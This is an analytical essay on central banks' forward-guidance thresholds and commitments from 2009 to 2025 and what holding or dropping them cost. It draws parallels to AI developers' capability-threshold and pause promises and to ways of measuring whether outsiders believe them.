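The unemployment rate is the number of people looking for work divided by the number who are either working or looking. It can fall because people find jobs or because they stop looking. Figures that the Bank of England published in August 2013 give an idea of how much people giving up the search can lower the rate. The UK had 50.8 million people aged 16 or over, and the participation rate, the share who were working or looking for work, was 63.4 percent. That made a labour force of about 32.2 million, of whom 2.5 million were unemployed.

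If the labour force had stayed the same size, about 260,000 unemployed people would have had to find jobs for the unemployment rate to fall from 7.8 to 7 percent. The rate would also have fallen to 7 percent if nobody had been hired but about 280,000 unemployed people had stopped looking for work, which would have lowered participation by only about half a percentage point. A central bank would normally want to keep interest rates lower for longer in the second case, but unemployment would reach the threshold at much the same time in both.

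Frankel (2014), a Harvard economist and former member of the president's Council of Economic Advisers, judged that people's unexpected exit from the labour force was probably the biggest component of the surprise fall in unemployment in the United States. He accepted that economic growth accounted for part of the longer fall in unemployment, and that some of the drop in participation came from baby boomers retiring.

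It mattered a great deal for interest rates how much of the drop in participation was due to retirement. Retired people were unlikely to come back, so if most of those leaving were retiring, low unemployment meant that employers were running short of workers. Discouraged workers might return when jobs became easier to find, in which case the economy had more slack than the unemployment rate suggested. Kahn (2014) reported in *The Fed's Guidance Dilemma* that economists were sharply divided over this in the month when the Federal Reserve abandoned its unemployment threshold. Both explanations were plausible, since participation had peaked in 2000 and begun to drop steeply after the recession started.

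When the Bank of England chose its threshold, it had warned of the same problem, that discouraged workers could bring the unemployment rate down without any fall in the number of people available for work. Weak productivity was the more important surprise in Britain. Output growth is roughly the growth in hours worked plus the growth in output per hour. If output grows by 2.5 percent, firms need 0.5 percent more hours of work when output per hour grows by 2 percent, but 2 percent more hours when output per hour grows by only 0.5 percent. With 29.7 million people employed and average hours unchanged, the difference is about 450,000 jobs.

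Those growth rates are illustrative, but the actual figures were close. British output grew by 1.9 percent in 2013, and almost half a million more people found work in the six months after the Bank announced its threshold. The committee had expected productivity to recover as demand did, which would have slowed the fall in unemployment. In February it reported no material pickup in productivity and lowered its estimate of how strongly it would respond to demand.

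Unemployment reached the threshold early, and to some extent the Bank had designed the threshold to work this way. Weak productivity had brought forward the point at which the committee would consider raising rates, as Carney had said it would. But when the committee looked at the wider evidence, it found little reason to raise them. Inflation had fallen from 2.9 percent in June 2013 to the 2 percent target in December, and wages were growing slowly.

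The Bank had also lowered its estimate of the equilibrium unemployment rate, because long-term unemployment had fallen unusually fast. In its view, the long-term unemployed hold wages down less than the recently unemployed do. When the long-term unemployed are a smaller share of the total, unemployment can fall further before wages accelerate. An unemployment rate of 7.1 percent therefore implied more slack under the February estimate than under the August one.

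The published unemployment figures were accurate in both countries, and the Bank of England had picked unemployment partly because statisticians seldom revise it much. But both banks cared about slack, and the link between unemployment and slack was much less reliable than the figures themselves.

### Whether the banks moved the goalposts

Some critics thought the banks were changing the rules to suit themselves. HuffPost UK's *R.I.P. Forward Guidance Thresholds* said a threshold was not a threshold when it did not suit one's agenda. A British column, *Forward Guidance Isn't What It Used to Be* (2014), complained that a policy meant to last three years was dropped after six months. Buckley wrote in *Carney's forward guidance replaced by traditional policymaking* that the Bank of England had given up a conditional commitment and gone back to weighing all the economic news as it came in. Johnstone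 (2014) reported in *Carney incorporates spare capacity into forward guidance* that analysts also found the new British guidance confusing.

The banks replied that a threshold had never been a trigger, and both had in fact made that distinction on the day they announced their guidance. The Bank of England had not promised three years of low rates either. Carney's letter expressly said that it was not promising low rates for any particular length of time, and the three years came from the Bank's unemployment forecast. Many professional forecasters seem to have understood this. By January 2014, the average forecast in a Reuters poll for when unemployment would reach 7 percent had moved about 18 months earlier, but the forecast for the first rate rise had moved only six months earlier.

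The stronger criticism of the thresholds is that they gave little information about when rates would rise. A promise not to raise rates before unemployment reaches a threshold is useful while unemployment is far above it, particularly if investors fear an early rise. The promise is much less useful when unemployment gets close, which is when investors most want to know what will happen next. Each bank therefore had to issue new guidance shortly before unemployment reached its threshold.

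The Federal Reserve's assurance that its intentions had not changed is also harder to assess than it looks. If the committee had always intended to wait until unemployment was near 5 percent, the 6.5 percent threshold was a poor description of its plans. The committee more likely intended to keep rates low until the economy had largely recovered, and in 2012 expected 6.5 percent unemployment to be a reasonable sign of that. Its projections from the time fit this reading, because they put the fall in unemployment and the first rate rise in roughly the same year. By 2014 the committee could keep to its broader intention only by abandoning the threshold.

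The three changes to the guidance fall into different categories.

| Change | Latest unemployment rate | What the bank did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve, December 2013 | 7.0 percent | Kept the number and added that rates would stay low "well past" it | Reinterpreted |
| Federal Reserve, March 2014 | 6.7 percent | Removed the number and substituted a general assessment | Replaced |
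| Bank of England, February 2014 | 7.1 percent | Left the promise in force until unemployment passed 7 percent, with new guidance to follow | Kept, then replaced |

The first of these is a borderline case. The original wording did not require the Federal Reserve to do anything once unemployment fell below 6.5 percent, so the added sentence did not relax any duty. It counts as a reinterpretation because it changed what people should expect at the threshold. The March 2014 change is a clearer case, since the committee withdrew the number while unemployment was still above it.

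Neither bank broke its literal promise, and both kept policy easy well after unemployment had reached their thresholds. But the promise was easy to keep, because inflation was low and neither bank had much wish to raise rates. Their conduct is therefore weak evidence about whether they would have kept rates down if inflation had been uncomfortably high but not quite high enough to end the guidance. Most of the escape clauses dealt with the risk of high inflation, and the banks never needed any of them.

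Both banks could decide that the unemployment rate no longer measured what they cared about, leave interest rates unchanged and still keep their word. An AI developer that reaches the same conclusion about a test behind one of its triggers could be right, but it also benefits from not having to act. Outsiders therefore have more reason to ask the developer for evidence than they had to ask the central banks.

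### Frankel's criticism

Frankel thought much of the criticism was unfair, because the banks had always hedged their guidance, were not violating a past promise, and should not be expected to stick rigidly to an old statement after conditions had changed unexpectedly. But he also thought the banks could have avoided the trouble, and he titled his article *Recent “U-turns” in Central Banks’ Forward Guidance Were Avoidable*.

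Frankel would have used nominal GDP, the total money value of what an economy produces. In December 2012, the month the Federal Reserve adopted its threshold, Frankel proposed a commitment to keep policy easy for as long as nominal GDP was below a target. When people stop looking for work, the unemployment rate falls but nominal GDP does not rise, so they could not have caused a nominal GDP threshold to be reached early. Frankel had warned at the time about the link between unemployment and participation. Frankel argued that a target or threshold is much more useful if the bank is unlikely to have to violate it or explain it away later.

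A nominal GDP threshold would not necessarily have worked better in practice. The Bank of England had considered and rejected one, partly because statisticians often revise the figures substantially. Weak productivity also made it hard for the Bank to decide what level or growth rate to require. A nominal GDP threshold might have avoided the American problem but only partly solved the British one.

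Frankel had become more doubtful by 2019. Frankel's Cato Institute essay, *Should Fed Be Constrained*, describes both unemployment thresholds as "abandoned" and cites them as evidence that even this minimal form of guidance had not worked. "Abandoned" is too strong, because both banks honoured the original condition and published new guidance. Frankel's main point was that central banks chronically fail to meet their commitments in general, usually because of unforeseen shocks rather than insincerity, and so any constraint on them should be very loose. Frankel still preferred nominal GDP to the alternatives but was no longer confident that a central bank could hit a target for it. The essay proposes only that the Federal Reserve add a row for nominal GDP to its table of published projections.

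In 2014 Frankel mostly blamed the choice of variable, but by 2019 he was criticising firm commitments of almost any kind. The two unemployment thresholds alone cannot support that broader claim, because they used the same variable during the same slow recovery. Frankel's other examples include money-supply targets that central banks repeatedly missed and a decade in which American inflation fell short of its target. These add evidence, but a target is harder to honour than a threshold. A central bank with an inflation target must achieve an outcome it only partly controls. Under their thresholds, the Federal Reserve and the Bank of England only had to refrain from raising rates, and both did.

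## Central-bank commitments that held, and what holding cost

The unemployment thresholds of 2012 and 2013 were easy for the two central banks to honour, because neither wanted to raise rates. But keeping a commitment can do harm once the assumptions behind it no longer hold. The Federal Reserve's guidance of 2020 is the main example, although economists disagree about how much harm it did.

### Canada's conditional commitment, 2009 to 2010

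In April 2009 the Bank of Canada (2009) cut its policy rate to 0.25 percent, which it regarded as the floor. It said the rate could be expected to stay there until the end of June 2010, "conditional on the outlook for inflation", so it could raise the rate earlier if that outlook changed. The Bank did not specify an inflation figure that would end the commitment, but it published a forecast in which inflation fell to minus 0.8 percent in late 2009 and returned to the 2 percent target only in the third quarter of 2011.

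The recovery was faster than that. A year later the Bank of Canada expected inflation to run slightly above 2 percent over the coming year, and had raised its 2010 growth forecast from 2.5 to 3.7 percent. It withdrew the commitment on 20 April 2010, about ten weeks early, and raised the rate to 0.5 percent on 1 June (Bank of Canada 2010).

The Bank of Canada's withdrawal of its commitment counts as keeping the promise, since the outlook for inflation had changed. The wording was loose, though, and the withdrawal statement mostly cited the better economic outlook in general. Mark Carney, then the Bank's governor, drew the connection more plainly in the Bank's *Guidance* (2012), saying that when the inflation outlook changed, the path of interest rates changed with it. He also thought the commitment had worked partly because the Bank backed it with almost $30 billion of exceptional lending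 programmes for as long as it lasted.

Dropping the commitment early had a modest effect on markets, which the Bank intended. Carney told a parliamentary committee that the decision shifted expectations of short-term rates and so removed some stimulus (openparliament.ca). The commitment had only ten weeks left to run, so the Bank did not face a long conflict between its promise and its inflation target.

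### What the Federal Reserve promised in September 2020

The Federal Reserve wrote its 2020 guidance after coming to regret earlier rate rises. When it raised rates in December 2015, the committee thought unemployment could fall to about 4.9 percent without pushing up inflation, and that it was already close to that level. By July 2019 unemployment had fallen to 3.7 percent, and inflation was still below 2 percent. Eggertsson and Kohn (2023), in *The Inflation Surge of the 2020s*, describe a growing consensus among policymakers that the early rises had been a mistake and had held back jobs.

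In August 2020 the Federal Reserve adopted a new policy framework. After long spells of low inflation, it would aim for inflation moderately above 2 percent so that the average was 2 percent. It would also stop responding to employment that looked too high, and respond only to "shortfalls" of employment from its maximum level.

The interest rate guidance followed on 16 September. The Federal Reserve expected to keep its rate between 0 and 0.25 percent until all of these were true:

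- labour market conditions had reached levels consistent with the committee's assessments of maximum employment;
- inflation had risen to 2 percent;
- inflation was on track to moderately exceed 2 percent for some time.

The 2020 guidance treated high inflation differently from the 2012 thresholds, and the difference later mattered a great deal. High projected inflation would have released the committee from its 2012 promise, but under the 2020 guidance high inflation met only two of the three conditions, and the committee still had to wait for the employment condition. Taken literally, the guidance put no limit on how high inflation could go while employment was short of its maximum.

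The committee included an escape clause in the statement, saying it would be prepared to adjust policy "if risks emerge that could impede the attainment of the Committee's goals". Robert Kaplan of the Dallas Fed still voted against the guidance because he wanted more flexibility once the economy was on track to reach the goals. Neel Kashkari of the Minneapolis Fed dissented in the other direction because he preferred to wait until core inflation, which excludes food and energy, reached 2 percent on a sustained basis.

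### Waiting for maximum employment

Inflation, measured by the price index that the Federal Reserve targets, passed 2 percent in March 2021. The committee left the guidance unchanged until November and first raised rates on 16 March 2022. The table shows the latest unemployment rate and twelve-month inflation rate available at four of the committee's meetings.

| Meeting | Inflation (percent) | Unemployment (percent) | Position on raising rates |
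|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 3.6 | 5.8 | Many think the economy still far from maximum employment |
| September 2021 | 4.2 | 5.2 | Some raise the possibility of a first rise by the end of 2022 |
| December 2021 | 5.0 | 4.2 | Inflation conditions met, employment condition not yet |
| March 2022 | 6.1 | 3.8 | First rise, of a quarter point |

Inflation for March itself turned out to be 6.6 percent, and core inflation was above 5 percent.

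The employment condition had no number, so the committee had to judge for itself when it was met, and the evidence was unusually hard to read. Before the pandemic, 80.5 percent of people of prime working age had jobs. In March 2021 the share was 76.9 percent, which suggested plenty of slack, but employers' complaints suggested the opposite. Eggertsson and Kohn use the ratio of vacancies to unemployed people, which averaged 0.63 between 1993 and 2008. It was already 0.88 in March 2021, passed 1 in May and was above 2 by the time rates rose, the highest since the Second World War. A committee that had put more weight on vacancies could have declared maximum employment many months earlier under the same wording.

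The Federal Reserve had also constrained itself through its bond purchases. In December 2020 it promised to keep buying at least $120 billion of bonds a month until it had made "substantial further progress" towards its goals. It then said it would give plenty of notice before slowing the purchases, and Jerome Powell, its chair, said it would not be appropriate to raise rates while they continued. Eggertsson and Kohn find nothing in the 2020 framework that required this sequence.

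### How much of the delay came from the promise

Romer and Romer (2024), in *Did the Federal Reserve's 2020 Policy Framework Limit Its Response to Inflation?*, searched the committee's statements and minutes and its leaders' speeches for policymakers' reasons for waiting. They conclude that the employment condition played a crucial part and that policymakers seem to have felt bound by it. The committee never invoked its escape clause, and in September 2021 even the members most eager to raise rates argued that a rise might be possible by the end of 2022 because the guidance's conditions might be met by then.

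The Federal Reserve might well have waited to raise rates even without its guidance, because nearly all forecasters expected the inflation to fade. As late as the last quarter of 2021, the median forecasts inside and outside the Fed had inflation falling from about 5 percent to about 2.5 percent in 2022. A rate rise takes time to work, so it could have hit the economy after the problem had gone. Inflation also surged in countries with quite different central banks, as the pandemic disrupted supply and Russia invaded Ukraine. Employ America's *In defense of the 2020 Fed framework's emphasis on full employment* disputes the claim that the employment goal was to blame. Even Eggertsson and Kohn, who criticize the guidance, concede that the delay "was not long" given what policymakers knew, and that investors' long-term inflation expectations hardly moved.

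Romer and Romer judge that both inflation conditions had been met by the middle of 2021, so the employment condition can explain at most about nine months of the delay in raising rates. The mistaken forecasts probably explain much of that. The decision in December is harder to explain by forecasts alone. By then the committee had stopped calling inflation transitory and agreed that the inflation conditions had been more than met, but it still announced that rates would stay near zero until the labour market reached maximum employment. The promise therefore probably accounts for the last few months of delay, when inflation was already about 5 percent.

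The critics disagree about which part of the new approach did the damage. Eggertsson and Kohn blame the average inflation target and the one-sided employment goal. Romer and Romer reply that neither was a constraint at the time. Inflation had averaged 3.8 percent a year between August 2020 and May 2021, so the averaging rule no longer called for more of it, and the committee did not think employment was above its maximum. Romer and Romer instead blame the more ambitious idea of maximum employment and the reluctance to act on forecasts. However, Cardamone, Consolvo and colleagues (2025) estimated that after 2020 the Federal Reserve's rate responded strongly to average inflation and not to current inflation. The two findings are compatible if the averaging rule made officials more relaxed about high inflation without forbidding them to raise rates. Eggertsson and Kohn suggest something similar.

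Waiting made the later tightening more abrupt. The policy rate rose from near zero to above 5 percent in little more than a year, which Eggertsson and Kohn think may have contributed to the financial instability of 2023. They think acting earlier would have reduced inflation slightly but not prevented the surge. In November 2022 Powell said of the promise to wait for both goals, "I don't think I would do that again."

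The committee may have been unwilling to use the escape clause because it worried that doing so would make its next promise less believable.

### What the 2025 review changed

The Federal Reserve's revised framework, published on 22 August 2025, dropped the plan to follow low inflation with deliberately higher inflation and went back to aiming for 2 percent regardless of past misses. It also removed the word "shortfalls". The new text still says that employment can sometimes run above estimates of its maximum without necessarily threatening price stability, but Powell explained that early action would probably be warranted if a tight labour market did threaten it. When the two goals conflict, the committee is to take a balanced approach that considers how far it is from each.

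These changes come close to what Romer and Romer had recommended. But the framework has no rule on how to word forward guidance, so the next time rates are at the floor, the committee could again require inflation and employment to both reach their goals before it raises rates.

An AI developer is less exposed to this kind of failure because a capability threshold does not stop it from adding safeguards early. The nearest equivalent is complacency, where a developer treats uncrossed thresholds as proof of safety although the danger comes from an ability its framework does not list. The assumptions behind a trigger can also become outdated, and the developer then bears the burden of safeguards or a pause that no longer reduce much risk.

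### The European Central Bank and the Bank of Japan

The European Central Bank's guidance of 22 July 2021 had no employment condition, and the bank was still late. It expected to keep rates at or below their present levels, with its deposit rate at minus 0.5 percent, until

- it saw inflation reaching 2 percent well before the end of its forecast period;
- it saw inflation staying there durably for the rest of that period;
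- it judged that underlying inflation had made enough progress to be consistent with 2 percent over the medium term.

Two of these conditions depended on the bank's own forecasts. In December 2021 inflation in the euro area was 5.0 percent, but staff expected it to be 1.8 percent in both 2023 and 2024, so the conditions for raising rates were not met. By June 2022 the forecasts for those years were 3.5 and 2.1 percent, and the bank said the conditions were met. It raised rates by half a point on 21 July, twice the rise it had signalled in June. By then inflation was 8.6 percent. The bank had kept its commitment, but doing so had delayed the rise because its earlier forecasts were too low.

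Athanasios Orphanides, a former governor of Cyprus's central bank, traces the error of the Federal Reserve and the European Central Bank to guidance that delayed the first rate rise while both banks went on buying assets (*The Forward Guidance Trap*, 2024). He told a conference that guidance is "not so helpful if upside surprises in inflation materialise" (Business Today, *Economist stresses forward monetary guidance could trap central banks*, 2023).

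Orphanides does not extend this criticism to the Bank of Japan, although it kept a similar promise for longer. In September 2016 the Bank committed to expanding the monetary base (cash plus commercial banks' deposits at the Bank) until inflation excluding fresh food exceeded 2 percent and stayed above it "in a stable manner". This measure of inflation passed 2 percent in April 2022 and peaked at 4.2 percent in January 2023. The Bank waited until 19 March 2024 to declare the condition met, and ended its negative interest rate the same day. The monetary base shrank temporarily from 2022 as emergency pandemic loans expired, but the Bank had promised only a rising trend over the long run.

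Japan had spent most of the previous two decades with inflation near or below zero, so the promise was meant to produce a period above 2 percent. Waiting contributed to the yen's fall from about 115 to the dollar in January 2022 to about 150 that October, which made imports more expensive, although rapidly rising American interest rates were a large part of the reason. Similar promises in the United States and Europe had different results because the Bank of Japan's main assumption, that inflation had trouble staying at 2 percent, remained plausible for much longer in Japan.

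### The Swiss franc floor, 2011 to 2015

The Swiss National Bank's promise was a trigger because it required the bank to act, not merely to wait. During the euro area's debt crisis, investors bought francs for safety, and in August 2011 the euro fell almost to one franc, which badly hurt Swiss exporters. On 6 September the bank announced that it would no longer tolerate a rate below 1.20 francs per euro and was prepared to buy foreign currency "in unlimited quantities". It gave no end date or conditions for stopping.

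The Swiss National Bank then enforced the floor for more than three years. In 2012 alone it bought foreign currency worth 188 billion francs. By the end of 2014 its foreign currency reserves were about 500 billion francs, roughly three-quarters of Switzerland's annual output. Anyone judging the bank by its record would have considered the promise highly credible.

The bank reaffirmed the floor in December 2014. On 12 January 2015 Jean-Pierre Danthine, its vice-chairman, said publicly that the floor had to remain a cornerstone of policy. Three days later the bank abolished it. The franc rose by as much as 30 percent against the euro within minutes, before settling at around one franc per euro. Swiss shares fell by almost 9 percent that day. The bank lost 23 billion francs over the year, mainly because its foreign holdings lost value in francs.

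The Swiss National Bank explained that the floor had been an exceptional and temporary measure. The euro was falling against the dollar and pulling the franc down with it, so the franc was less overvalued than in 2011. Holding the floor would have required ever larger purchases of foreign currency. The European Central Bank was also about to start large-scale purchases of government bonds, which would probably weaken the euro further. The Swiss bank's earlier interventions were therefore a poor guide to what it would do once the expected cost of holding the floor rose sharply.

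The bank could hardly have given notice. If investors had known it was about to drop the floor, they would have rushed to sell it euros at 1.20 francs, and it would have had to buy them all. Officials therefore had to sound fully committed until the last moment, so their assurances were least informative when investors most needed them. An AI developer that plans to drop a promise to pause faces no such run, so it has a much weaker excuse for giving no warning.

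## Whether anyone believed the thresholds

A promise of low interest rates helps in a recession only if people believe it at the time, so a central bank's later conduct cannot show whether its promise worked. Economists have instead looked for signs of belief in market prices and surveys. They have found reasonably good evidence that guidance moved expected interest rates and made people's expectations more alike, especially when it named a distant date. Commentators often merge these two claims with a third, that guidance convinced people the bank would hold rates down even when it would rather raise them. The evidence for the third claim is much weaker, and an AI developer's promise to pause depends on that kind of belief.

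### How economists measure belief

The price of an interest-rate futures contract shows roughly the short-term rate that traders expect on a given date. Researchers compare the price shortly before and after an announcement to limit the effect of other news. Options give more detail. Each one pays out only if the rate ends up beyond a stated level, so the prices of options at many levels together imply the odds of each outcome. Both kinds of price also include some compensation for risk, so they are imperfect forecasts.

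Another method measures how yields respond to economic news. If investors are sure the policy rate will stay at zero for two years, a strong jobs report should hardly move the yield on a two-year bond. Swanson and Williams (2014), in *Measuring the Effect of the Zero Lower Bound*, compared how strongly US government bond yields responded to news with how strongly they had responded between 1990 and 2000. A score of 1 means a yield reacts as it did then, and 0 means it does not react. If a surprise once moved the two-year yield by 5 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) and now moves it by 2, the score is 0.4.

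Surveys are a direct way to find out whether people believed the thresholds. The monthly Blue Chip survey covers professional forecasters, and before each meeting of the rate-setting committee, the New York Fed surveys the dealers it trades with. The main studies rely on traders and professional forecasters, so they reveal little about what other businesses or households believed. Surveys of firms could show whether a promise reached the people who hire and invest.

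### A forecast or a promise

In January 2012 the Federal Reserve said that economic conditions were likely to warrant exceptionally low rates at least through late 2014. Campbell, Evans and colleagues (2012), in *Macroeconomic Effects of Federal Reserve Forward Guidance*, named two ways to read this. Delphic guidance, named after the oracle, is a forecast of the economy and the bank's likely response. Odyssean guidance, named after Odysseus, who had himself tied to the mast, is a promise to keep rates low for longer than the bank would otherwise choose. Although Charles Evans regularly attended the Fed's policy meetings, the paper uses only public information and treats the meaning of "late 2014" as an open question.

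Expected interest rates fall whether people hear a forecast or a promise, but the effects on the economy differ. People may spend less if they hear a forecast, because they learn that the central bank expects a weak economy. If they hear a promise and believe it, they should expect more jobs and somewhat higher inflation.

Campbell and colleagues tried to tell the two apart by looking at how forecasters revised their views after Federal Reserve announcements. Between February 1994 and June 2007, when an announcement raised expected future rates, forecasters lowered their unemployment forecasts for the next three quarters and raised their inflation forecasts. In standard theory, an unexpected tightening should do the opposite. The forecasters had apparently concluded that the Federal Reserve knew something good about the economy that they did not. Data from the financial crisis suggested the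 same but were too imprecise for firm conclusions.

Markets can also predict a central bank's decisions very well without believing that it has bound itself. From 1996 to 2007, the rate markets expected a year ahead typically differed by only 9 basis points from the rate implied by a simple policy rule. Campbell and colleagues acknowledge that a bank committed to the rule would look the same in these data as one that followed it by habit.

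### Whether expected rates moved

The clearest effect came on 9 August 2011, when the Federal Reserve surprised markets by naming a date, mid-2013, for the first time. In the dealer survey before the announcement, the average probability of a first rate rise in the second half of 2013 or later was 18 percent. In the next survey it was 78 percent (Femia, Friedman and Sack, 2013, *The Effects of Policy Guidance on Perceptions of the Fed's Reaction Function*). Blue Chip forecasters, who had put the first rise between two and five quarters away ever since rates reached zero, now put it at least seven quarters away.

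The table gives Femia and colleagues' findings for the three times the Federal Reserve named a date. The futures columns show the one-day change in basis points.

| Announcement | Date named | Futures two years ahead | Futures three years ahead | Dealers' probability, in the next survey, of a first rise after that date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2011 | Mid-2013 | −26 | −21 | 78 percent |
| January 2012 | Late 2014 | −6 | −17 | 37 percent |
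| September 2012 | Mid-2015 | −5 | −6 | 59 percent |

The BIS article looked at futures two years ahead and found signs that the effect was diminishing. The choice of horizon partly explains this, because in January 2012 the fall was larger three years ahead, close to the new date. Investors had also expected the later announcements, so prices had already moved somewhat.

The unemployment threshold of December 2012 had essentially no measurable effect on futures. This doesn't show that investors disbelieved it, since the Federal Reserve was not trying to move expectations much. The Federal Reserve also announced asset purchases the same day, which makes the effect of the wording hard to isolate. December 2013 is even harder to interpret, because the Federal Reserve issued its "well past" guidance together with news that it would slow its asset purchases. That news should have pushed rates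 up, but they barely moved, perhaps because the guidance offset it.

In Britain, an informal remark lowered interest rate expectations more than the formal threshold did. Two-year futures rates fell by more than 10 basis points in July 2013, when the Bank of England's committee questioned the rate rises that markets were expecting, but did not fall in August, when it introduced the 7 percent unemployment threshold.

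The American evidence is stronger over a longer period. In *Measuring the Effects of Federal Reserve Forward Guidance and Asset Purchases*, Swanson separated the effects of the two tools between 2009 and 2015 and found that both were substantial, similar in size to those of ordinary rate changes before 2009. Guidance was more effective than asset purchases at moving short-term government bond yields.

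### Whether expectations came closer together

Guidance can also make people more certain about interest rates without changing the rate they expect on average. The BIS article found that futures prices one year ahead were generally less volatile while guidance was in force, but the pattern was weaker at two and five years. In mid-2013, the prospect that the Federal Reserve would slow its asset purchases made interest rate futures in Britain and the euro area much more volatile. By the time American volatility rose again in late summer, the Bank of England and the European Central Bank had both given guidance, and the effect on their markets was smaller. Guidance may have sheltered those markets, but this is only one rough comparison between two episodes.

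*Can more public information raise uncertainty?* (Ehrmann, Gaballo and colleagues, 2019) compared types of guidance across seven countries, using periods up to the end of 2016 when the policy rate was 1 percent or less. It measured how strongly government bond yields reacted to economic news and how much professional forecasters disagreed about future interest rates.

| Type of guidance | Reaction of bond yields to news | Disagreement among forecasters |
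|---|---|---|
| Date more than 18 months away | Almost disappeared | Fell |
| Economic threshold | Fell, but did not disappear | Fell |
| No date or figure | Unchanged | No clear effect |
| Date 18 months away or less | Rose substantially | No clear effect |

It makes sense that yields still reacted to news under a threshold, because a jobs report helps investors work out when unemployment will reach it. Ehrmann and colleagues explain the more surprising result for nearby dates with a model in which investors learn from market prices as well as public statements. Each investor knows a little about the economy, and trading combines that knowledge in the price. When a central bank issues guidance, investors rely less on their own knowledge, so prices become less informative. Strong guidance more than makes up for this loss, but weak guidance may leave investors less certain than before and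 more responsive to the next piece of public news.

*Forward Guidance under Disagreement*, a study of the Federal Reserve's guidance since mid-2011, also finds that dates reduced the reaction to news more than thresholds did. But some of the reaction returned when the committee's published rate projections were far apart, which suggests that investors saw a divided committee as less committed. Amodeo (2026) studies disagreement between the Federal Reserve and markets, including disagreement about guidance. An unexpected tightening reduces economic activity in the usual way when this disagreement is low, but when it is high, the effect on industrial production shrinks and can change sign.

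In *Forward Guidance and Heterogeneous Beliefs*, Andrade, Gaballo and colleagues found that participants in the Survey of Professional Forecasters agreed between late 2011 and late 2012 that American interest rates would stay low for a long time. They disagreed about the reasons, with some taking the guidance as bad news about the economy and others as a sign of easier policy.

A weak reaction to news is poor evidence that investors trust a promise. Swanson and Williams found that the two-year yield reacted about normally to news until late 2011, and five- and ten-year yields until the last weeks of 2012, when their data end. The two-year yield's reaction weakened soon after the first date-based guidance, but an investor who expected a long slump would also have ignored a good jobs report. Raskin (2013) showed that the zero lower bound itself distorts this kind of test, and used the odds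 implied by options instead.

### Whether people expected the banks to keep an inconvenient promise

The best evidence on this point comes from September 2011, when the New York Fed began asking dealers how far unemployment would have to fall before the Federal Reserve raised rates if inflation were 1, 2 or 3 percent. If guidance only made dealers gloomier about the economy, they should expect the first rise later but give the same unemployment rates as before. Giving lower unemployment rates would mean that they expected the committee to behave differently.

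Femia and colleagues compared the answers with a rule that Janet Yellen had cited in speeches. With π for inflation and u for unemployment, both in percent, it sets

policy rate = 2 + π + 0.5(π − 2) + 2.3(5.6 − u).

With inflation at 2 percent, the rule first gives a policy rate of 0.5 percent when unemployment has fallen to about 7.1 percent. In September 2011 the median dealer expected the first rate rise when unemployment was 7.5 percent, a little earlier than under the rule. After the Federal Reserve extended its date to mid-2015, the median dealer expected the first rise at about 6.5 percent unemployment, when the rule would already have put the rate at about 1.9 percent. Raskin's options data also show a meaningful change in how investors expected the committee to respond to the economy.

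The December 2012 threshold added little, since the unemployment rate dealers had given for 2 percent inflation already matched the one in the threshold. Femia and colleagues think the threshold may have made dealers more certain of what they already believed.

The dealers' answers still don't show that they trusted the Federal Reserve to act against its later wishes. They may have thought that the committee now cared more about unemployment and would want to keep rates low even without a promise. They also expected an earlier rate rise if inflation was higher. The threshold would have been tested if unemployment had been slightly above 6.5 percent and projected inflation between 2 percent and the guidance's limit of 2.5 percent. The guidance would then have called for low rates, while the dealers' earlier answers pointed to a rise. (The comparison is rough, because the dealers answered about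 actual inflation and the threshold used a projection.) Inflation stayed too low for that test to happen.

Femia and colleagues note that dealers gave the later dates much lower odds than mid-2013. This fits the committee's description of its guidance as a forecast rather than a commitment, though more distant dates are also harder to predict.

Some later work is more favourable to the idea of a promise. Campbell, Fisher and colleagues (2017), in *Forward Guidance and Macroeconomic Outcomes since the Financial Crisis*, attribute the forecasters' puzzling revisions entirely to Delphic guidance. But much of the movement in futures prices on announcement days remains unexplained, which leaves room for Odyssean guidance too. They also estimate that Odyssean guidance increased economic activity and brought inflation closer to target from late 2011. They reached this estimate by comparing actual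 policy with a policy rule, without directly observing the beliefs behind it.

Dealers changed their expectations again in 2020, after the Federal Reserve adopted its new framework. They expected higher inflation and lower unemployment at the next rate rise, according to Liberty Street Economics, a New York Fed blog. They were right about the direction, but they could have reached this view just because the committee had announced new priorities, without expecting it to keep a promise it regretted.

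The evidence for the Bank of England is even thinner. The Reuters poll of January 2014 suggests that forecasters knew the threshold was not a trigger, but it does not show whether they expected the Bank to keep rates low through an uncomfortable rise in inflation.

### How to measure belief in an AI developer's promise

The difference between a forecast and a promise applies to AI developers too. Suppose a developer says it will not release a model above a capability threshold without adequate safeguards. Outsiders may expect it to comply only because they forecast that the safeguards will be ready in time. Whether they trust the promise itself depends on what they expect the developer to do if the safeguards are late and a rival is about to launch. Asking people only whether the developer will keep its word doesn't separate that trust from the forecast.

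Conditional forecasting questions could separate belief that a developer will declare a crossing from belief that it will then respond as promised. In an invented example, forecasters put the chance that a developer's next model will have the dangerous capability at 50 percent, the chance that the developer will declare this at 30 percent, and the chance that it will both declare the crossing and respond as promised at 24 percent. Assuming the developer never declares a crossing by mistake, these forecasts imply that it will keep its promise in 80 percent of the cases it declares (24 out of 30), but in only 48 percent of the cases in which the model has the capability (24 out of 50). The higher figure makes the promise look credible, but it leaves out crossings that the developer never declares. Asking the same questions on the assumption that a competitor has already released a similar model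 could test belief in a promise that would be expensive to keep.

The published frameworks give forecasting questions a condition and a response, but often no outcome that outsiders can check. A futures contract settles on a published interest rate. Deciding whether a model gives "meaningful" help to a novice, or whether a company really stopped work, requires information that the developer holds. If forecasters doubt that whoever resolves the question will get that information, their answers will partly be predictions about the ruling.

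Employees are likely to know better than outsiders whether safeguards are on schedule and how managers treat awkward test results. An anonymous survey could ask them how likely the company would be to delay a finished model by three months if its framework required the delay. The answers could be biased in either direction, because those who trusted the promise least may have left, while some who stayed may exaggerate their doubts to pressure managers. Changes in the answers over time would probably be more informative than the results of any single survey.

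A developer that expects to keep a costly promise should warn its investors that launches may be delayed. A general warning is weak evidence, because lawyers tend to list remote risks along with likely ones. An estimate of lost revenue would be stronger. If the developer's shares are publicly traded, researchers could also study how the price moves when it announces that a model has crossed a threshold. They would face the same problem as with central banks, because the announcement may push the price up by revealing that the model is more capable than investors thought, and down because the release may be late.

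Rivals' conduct is even harder to interpret, because a competitor that believed a developer would pause might speed up to take its customers, or might feel able to slow down too. Criticism after a developer drops a promise, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause, is also a poor measure of belief, because people can value a promise they never thought very likely to be kept.

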